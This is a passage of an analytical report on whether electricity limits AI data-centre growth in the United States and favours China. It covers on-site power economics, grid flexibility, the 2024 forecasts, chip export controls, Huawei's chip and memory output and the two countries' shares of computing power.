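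On-site plants still power only a small part of American AI. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026, but forecasts that only about 3 GW of US data centre capacity will run on it by the end of 2026. The other orders still depend on loans, permits, pipelines and skilled workers. Some projects have already failed, and their turbines are now for sale second-hand.

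### Why developers pay more for speed

Power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put the price of a gas plant for a 1 GW data centre at about $5 billion. Doubling that price would add only about 14 percent to the cost of a site like New Carlisle. At 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the industrial price in Houston, the electricity to run 1 GW all year costs about $480 million, compared with $7 billion a year for the site if its $35 billion cost is spread over five years.

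Delay costs far more, because a company renting out AI chips can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Pandey and colleagues, so starting six months early would pay for the whole power plant. Holbrook and colleagues say a developer selling access to its own models can take in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to cover the plant in about 20 days. That applies only to chips serving paying customers, and AI companies use many of theirs for research and training.

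Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a study from November, built the value of speed into the price of electricity. They simulated AI training sites at 4,317 locations across the mainland United States. At each one they compared a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant and two designs of off-grid solar farm with batteries, each sized to run the site at least 99 percent of the time. Their measure of cost is:

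speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Costs and electricity are both discounted by 7 percent a year. The value of lost computing is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they wait for power and by $2.40, the hourly rent of an H100. For a site with 100,000 chips, each year of waiting costs $2.1 billion.

One analysis assumes that solar and batteries take two years to build, a gas plant four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state. In West Texas, its cheapest solar design produces electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about five times the Houston grid price. For a 100,000-chip site, the difference is roughly $190 million a year. A year of delay costs as much as paying this difference for eleven years.

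After this adjustment, solar with batteries was cheapest at 85 percent of locations and the grid at the other 15 percent. When the researchers cut the assumed building time for gas plants to three years, solar was cheapest at 55 percent, gas at 35 percent and the grid at 9 percent. The cheapest solar design keeps the electricity as direct current, which panels produce and chips use. This saves 18 percent on average, but nobody has tested such a system at 100 MW or more.

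The finding that speed matters more than the price of power is more robust than the ranking of technologies. Newkirk and colleagues lacked better data on waits for data centres, so they took grid waits from the queue for power plants. They also left out piston engines, fuel cells and rented turbines, which developers have used to save time. The rental price of chips probably overstates the loss from waiting, because it covers the cost of the chips, and a company that expects a four-year wait can delay buying them. Even so, at the median location, solar beats the grid if an hour of chip time is worth at least $1.61.

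Solar also has practical limits. The batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell, so power can cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, even if both receive the same sunlight over a year. A large site needs hundreds or thousands of acres. Newkirk and colleagues also warn that trade disputes could delay supplies of panels and battery materials.

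### Using less power at peak times, or in more places

Data centres could also fit into the existing grid by using less power when demand is highest. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American power plants could serve another 76 GW if new large customers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual consumption at those times (cited by Ostrovsky). The total passes 100 GW with deeper cuts, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*. Giving up 0.25 percent is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, though operators would more likely make partial cuts over a longer time.

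A company earning $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt would lose only $25 million to $30 million of that, so other obstacles matter more. Duke's estimate covers what power plants can supply, not whether local lines could carry it. Grid operators also need to be sure that customers will cut back when told to, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect rules and contracts to slow adoption.

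Texas has gone furthest in connecting data centres that accept limits on their grid use. Under rules in force since July 2026, a data centre can connect sooner if it lets the grid operator reduce its consumption until new lines are ready. Another option is for a 1,000 MW site to draw at most, say, 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself.

Developers can also split a training run between sites so that no single grid has to supply all of it, though the total demand for power stays the same. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites. Each site would process part of every batch of training data and calculate how the model should change. The sites would then combine their results over fibre-optic cables before updating the model. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split runs this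 way.

### The dispute over how much power matters

CSIS calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing, more pressing than access to advanced chips. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, published by Epoch AI in December 2025, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argue instead that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, points out that inflation-adjusted American electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, which is evidence that weak demand kept output flat. He expects supply to grow now that customers want more power, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the electricity to run them.

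SemiAnalysis expects the grid to run out of spare capacity, which fits CSIS's view, but its analysts think developers will get round the problem, with on-site plants powering well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They also report that turbine shortages proved much easier to overcome than many people had feared. Their view is close to Epoch AI's on the main question, though the firm sells research on the companies that make this equipment.

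Much of the disagreement is about what counts as available power. Cheap grid connections in Virginia are scarce, and CSIS is right that a developer who insists on one may wait for years. Electricity at two or three times the usual price is much easier to get. Engines and small turbines mostly take one to three years to arrive, and a large data centre takes up to two years to build, so a developer who orders early can often have both ready at about the same time. The first of the three claims therefore holds in a weak form. Power shortages delay American data centres, raise their cost and push them towards states such as Texas, but have not stopped rapid growth.

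### Checking the 2024 forecasts

Aschenbrenner forecast a 1 GW cluster for 2026, and at least one site has reached that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026 with 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone, ahead of Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). Cooling and other equipment would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

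Some sites have run late. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene appear to have done so. The other two, which belong to Microsoft and Meta, ranked below Abilene in November and were probably still just under 1 GW, assuming Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling.

The forecasts for later years look too high. Since mid-2024, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The slower trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had power needs doubling every year. The table extends both from 1 GW in 2026:

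| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every year | Largest planned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 GW | 5 GW | 4 GW | 2.3 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 28 GW | 16 GW | – |

The planned site is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, due in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's trend runs to 2028, so its later part rests on plans like this one. Growing from New Carlisle's present size to 2.3 GW by then would mean doubling only every 16 months. But Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has begun, and builders can finish one in under two years, so a larger one could still be built by the end of 2028. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training run will use just over 4 GW in 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

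Aschenbrenner's forecast for AI as a whole has held up better. He expected AI worldwide to need power equal to 20 percent of US generation by 2028, an average of 97 GW. Epoch AI put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so AI data centres were using about 18 to 24 GW. Ostrovsky says data centres' power needs have been doubling every year. At that rate, the total would pass 97 GW in the first half of 2028. Developers have been adding computing about as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they have spread it over many more sites.

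### What could still slow construction

Household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. It attributes the rise to several causes, including storm damage, fuel prices and the cost of strengthening the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average prices tended to be lower in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, however, wholesale prices in early 2026 were 76 percent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

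Voters are angry about rising electricity bills, whatever the cause. *We Need to Uberize the Power Grid for AI* (Denning, 2025) links rising bills to the upset victory of two Democrats in elections for Georgia's utility regulator. Axios' *Future of Energy* describes local campaigns against data centres, and the civil rights organisation NAACP held an event called "Stop Dirty Data". On-site plants spare other customers some of the cost of expanding the grid, but they bring pollution closer to people who live near the data centres.

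The federal government has mostly tried to speed up the supply of power to data centres. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centres next to power plants, and it has begun work on faster connections for customers above 20 MW. In June 2026 it approved a fast track for PJM to study new power plants in about ten months. But the states issue most permits and set household electricity rates, so they can still delay projects that the federal government supports.

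Money is a less immediate limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need to borrow or draw on savings. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the next constraint on the leading companies. Smaller developers are more exposed to funding problems. Shares in Fermi, which is planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, fell by 34 percent in a day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million funding agreement.

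Chips may now be scarcer than power. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, forecast that power would run short before chip manufacturing capacity did. Nadella's unused chips were consistent with that forecast. But in January 2026 C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told investors that cloud companies had arranged their power years in advance and that they saw TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips use, had already found buyers for its entire 2026 output. The second claim, that power limits American AI more than chips do, was plausible for some companies in 2025, but by 2026 the evidence for it was weak.

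## China's ample power and limited supply of AI chips

The third claim, that a shortage of power in America favours China, depends on how much spare electricity and how many chips Chinese companies have. China has spare electricity, though less than people often assume. Its companies have far fewer chips than they need.

### How much power is spare

In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, who has studied Chinese electricity for years, said that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with 15 percent for a typical American grid. He said that China treats AI data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply".

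The two percentages are not comparable. American grid operators count only the power they can rely on when demand peaks, so solar farms add little to their margins. The Chinese figure makes sense only if it counts wind and solar farms more or less in full. China had 3,350 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, and demand peaked at about 1,510 GW the following summer, so its margin was about 120 percent if all capacity is counted. The same calculation for the United States, where demand peaked at about 760 GW, gives about 60 percent. Without wind, solar and batteries, the margins drop to about 28 percent for China and 22 percent for the United States. These lower figures understate the margins on hot afternoons, when solar farms help meet demand, but not on hot evenings, when they produce nothing.

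China has also run short of power despite having ample generating capacity. In September 2021, its capacity was nearly twice its peak demand. But the price of coal had soared while the government capped the price of electricity, so many power companies were losing money by running their plants and cut their output. About twenty provinces rationed power. In August 2022, a drought halved hydropower output in Sichuan, which gets most of its electricity from dams, and the province closed factories for more than a week.

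China's electricity surplus is more convincing over a whole year than at peak demand. In most hours, China could generate far more electricity by burning more coal in its underused thermal plants, which Fishman called undesirable but "doable".

Some clean power also goes to waste. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that China discarded 6.6 percent of its solar output in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier, because of oversupply or full transmission lines. In Tibet the share was 34 percent. At the national rate, China would waste about 80 TWh over a full year, nearly half of the 170 TWh that its data centres used in 2025. However, most of the waste occurs around midday in remote provinces, and data centres also need power at night.

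Forecasts for 2030 show China with plenty of power for AI. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025 that the country would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by then, roughly three times what it expected all the world's data centres to need. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cites an estimate from the bank Macquarie that the power Chinese AI will need by 2030 equals 1 to 5 percent of what the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States.

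Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centres will use in 2030 vary widely. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, cited by Reuters, expect about 400 TWh, or 3 percent of the country's electricity use. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports official projections of around 800 TWh. Even 800 TWh would take only about a quarter of the growth in generation, if generation keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025.

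### East Data, West Compute

In 2021 the government began a programme called "East Data, West Compute" to move data centres to the power-rich west, where land is also cheap. Work that can wait, such as training models and storing data, goes west, while services that need quick responses stay near their users in the east. Building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. It adds that coal still supplies about 70 percent of Chinese data centres' electricity.

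The programme set off a construction boom in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and other western regions. Many of the new data centres have few customers, and Reuters found that some used as little as 20 percent of their computing capacity. Reuters blames slow data transfer, which makes the centres unsuitable for services that must respond immediately.

Distance alone causes little delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip over 1,500 kilometres of cable takes 15 milliseconds, which a chatbot's user would not notice. Congested networks and equipment add more delay. But slow connections should matter little for training, so they can't fully explain the idle sites. A shortage of advanced chips is probably part of the reason, because older chips are of little use for training a large model.

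China can build data centres quickly in its west once chips arrive. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* estimates that a Chinese company could in principle open a 100 MW training site in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, within a year. Li reports that Ulanqab and nearby Hohhot signed 13 projects worth 136 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in August 2026, with companies including ByteDance's cloud business. China can also send western power east. By July 2026, it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines and could transfer more than 380 GW between regions.

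### What cheap power can make up for

Chinese chips do less computing per watt than American ones, so cheap electricity is worth more to a company that has to use them. Ma's article includes a translated analysis by Weijin Research that compares two systems from 2025: Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. Huawei's system has 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but uses 3.9 times the electricity.

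| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per trillion operations | 1.87 joules | 0.81 joules |
| Trillion operations a second per watt | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Electricity price per kWh | 5.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Electricity cost of 10^21 operations | $29 | $20 |

The Chinese price applies to data centres that use domestic chips in the programme's hubs, where subsidies have brought it below 0.4 yuan. Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou already charged industrial customers about 30 percent less than coastal provinces did. The American price is the national industrial average.

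Cheap power therefore only partly makes up for the difference in efficiency. Electricity for the same amount of computing still costs about 1.4 times as much in China. To break even, a Chinese data centre would have to pay less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial power in Houston costs about as much as the subsidised Chinese power, and data centres there can run much more efficient systems.

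The extra cost is easy to bear, because electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. The physical supply of power matters more. Huawei's system needs about 2.3 GW for every gigawatt that Nvidia's would use. Finding the extra 1.3 GW is much easier in Inner Mongolia than in Virginia, but a company must first obtain the chips.

### Export controls and Beijing's response

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that met the limits, and the US government tightened the rules. In 2025 the government blocked sales of one of these weaker chips, the H20, but later let Nvidia resume them.

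At the end of that year, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip from the same generation as the H100. The US government began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

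Beijing then restricted imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, and this choice accounts for part of China's chip shortage. Several internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, but in November 2026 about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October. It has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why.

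Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, though the US now restricts this too. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power from advanced American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits. Companies with plentiful electricity at home would have less reason to rent computing abroad if they could get the chips in China.

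### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Combining the differences in volume and performance gives Nvidia about 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei.

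Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, because export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make such machines itself before 2030. In the meantime, Huawei is making its chips larger and wiring thousands of them together. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips will not have them until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar.

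For now, memory limits China's output of AI chips more than processor production does. SMIC could make enough processors for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year, according to the University of Washington, but each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025 the Chinese memory company CXMT made enough HBM for only about 250,000 chips. In November 2026 there was still no Chinese company producing HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the memory's manufacturer.

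Prices also point to a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The increase was at least $6,000. If a card draws 1.5 kW all year, running it in China instead of the US saves about $460 a year at the electricity prices in the table. At that rate, it would take at least 13 years to recover the price increase.

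Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it had no foreign memory, down from just under 4 percent in 2026. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, the figure would rise only to about 11 percent.

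Huawei and other Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But their larger share of the Chinese market does not increase China's share of the world's computing power.

### The two countries' computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of new computing rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which instead looked at who bought the leading chips, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent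 at the end of 2025 and that their share had fallen over time.

These estimates are all rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak speed, not its memory, which affects how much of that speed a model can use. But no plausible correction would close a gap this wide.

The difference between the largest US and Chinese sites is wider still. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it had probably installed. They estimated that the campus holds about 113,000 chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or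 slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.8 kW |

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing power of the Huawei Horinger site in China but uses less than 6 times the electricity, so Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power per unit of computing. That is close to the ratio Weijin Research found for the two systems. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

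Chinese state media give more attention to the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou. 陈 (2026), in *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that builders finished the cluster in July 2026 using Chinese chips, including some from Hygon, and that work on a second cluster of the same size has begun. *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (人民日报, 2026), an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, says the cluster was running at full load within a week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day.

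The number of processors is a poor guide to the cluster's computing power. If each matched Huawei's 910C, the system would have about 76,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Horinger. The cluster also serves universities and companies across the country, for work ranging from weather forecasting to drug research. 陈 reports that more than 70 applications have run on 10,000 processors, a tenth of the cluster. The Sugon 8000 is good evidence that China can build a large system without foreign chips and find users for it, but weak evidence that China can train a model at the scale of the largest American sites.

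### How much power a million chips would need

By a simple calculation, the generating capacity China adds in a day could power a million AI chips. China added 543 GW in 2025, or about 1.5 GW a day, and a million chips at 1.5 kW each, roughly the figure at Horinger, need 1.5 GW.

But those chips run around the clock, and China's average generation grew by only 55 GW in 2025, or 0.15 GW a day. At that rate, a million chips need ten days' growth. The table repeats the calculation for Huawei's expected output in 2026 and for the number of similar chips needed to match Nvidia's output. It excludes electricity for cooling.

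| | Chips | Power | Growth in capacity | Growth in generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple example | 1 million | 1.5 GW | 1 day | 10 days |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 1.5 million | 2.3 GW | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| Enough to match Nvidia | 37.5 million | 56 GW | 38 days | 1 year |

All the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 would need only about 4 percent of a year's growth in Chinese electricity. Even if every chip were as good as a 910C, together they would have only about as much computing power as Colossus 2. At this level of chip production, China could add power plants at a quarter of its current rate and still have enough electricity for AI.

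To match Nvidia's output with chips this inefficient, however, China would need a full year's growth in electricity generation to power each year's chips. It could probably manage that by burning more coal in plants that now sit partly idle, but electricity would become a significant consideration.

### Whether power could become decisive

The argument that China's power will matter more later assumes that chip production will grow faster than the American grid. Yew and Wen report that Elon Musk predicts China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Chip designers bring out new products every year or two, while a transmission line can take a decade to build. Huawei plans to improve its chips' performance sevenfold over the next two generations. Aschenbrenner thought that China might make enough chips with an older process.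 Weaker chips can also be used to answer users' questions even if they are poor for training, and Bernstein expects China to have more of these than it needs by 2028.

Somala and Bye, however, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the total computing power it produces. Money is another limit. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than analysts expect Amazon alone to invest across all its businesses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

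Timing also counts against China. Its ample electricity helps most while American developers are short of power. That shortage should be worst over the next few years, until on-site plants become common, but Chinese companies will also have the fewest chips in those years. China would gain a lasting advantage only if American developers were still short of power in the 2030s and Chinese chip factories had largely caught up by then. Both could happen, but electricity is not deciding the race today. If it were, China's share of the world's computing power should be growing, and it appears to be shrinking.

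A change in policy could ease China's chip shortage faster than any improvement in Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. At about 1.4 kW each, including cooling and networking, the chips would need 4.2 GW, roughly the amount by which Chinese generation grows in four weeks.
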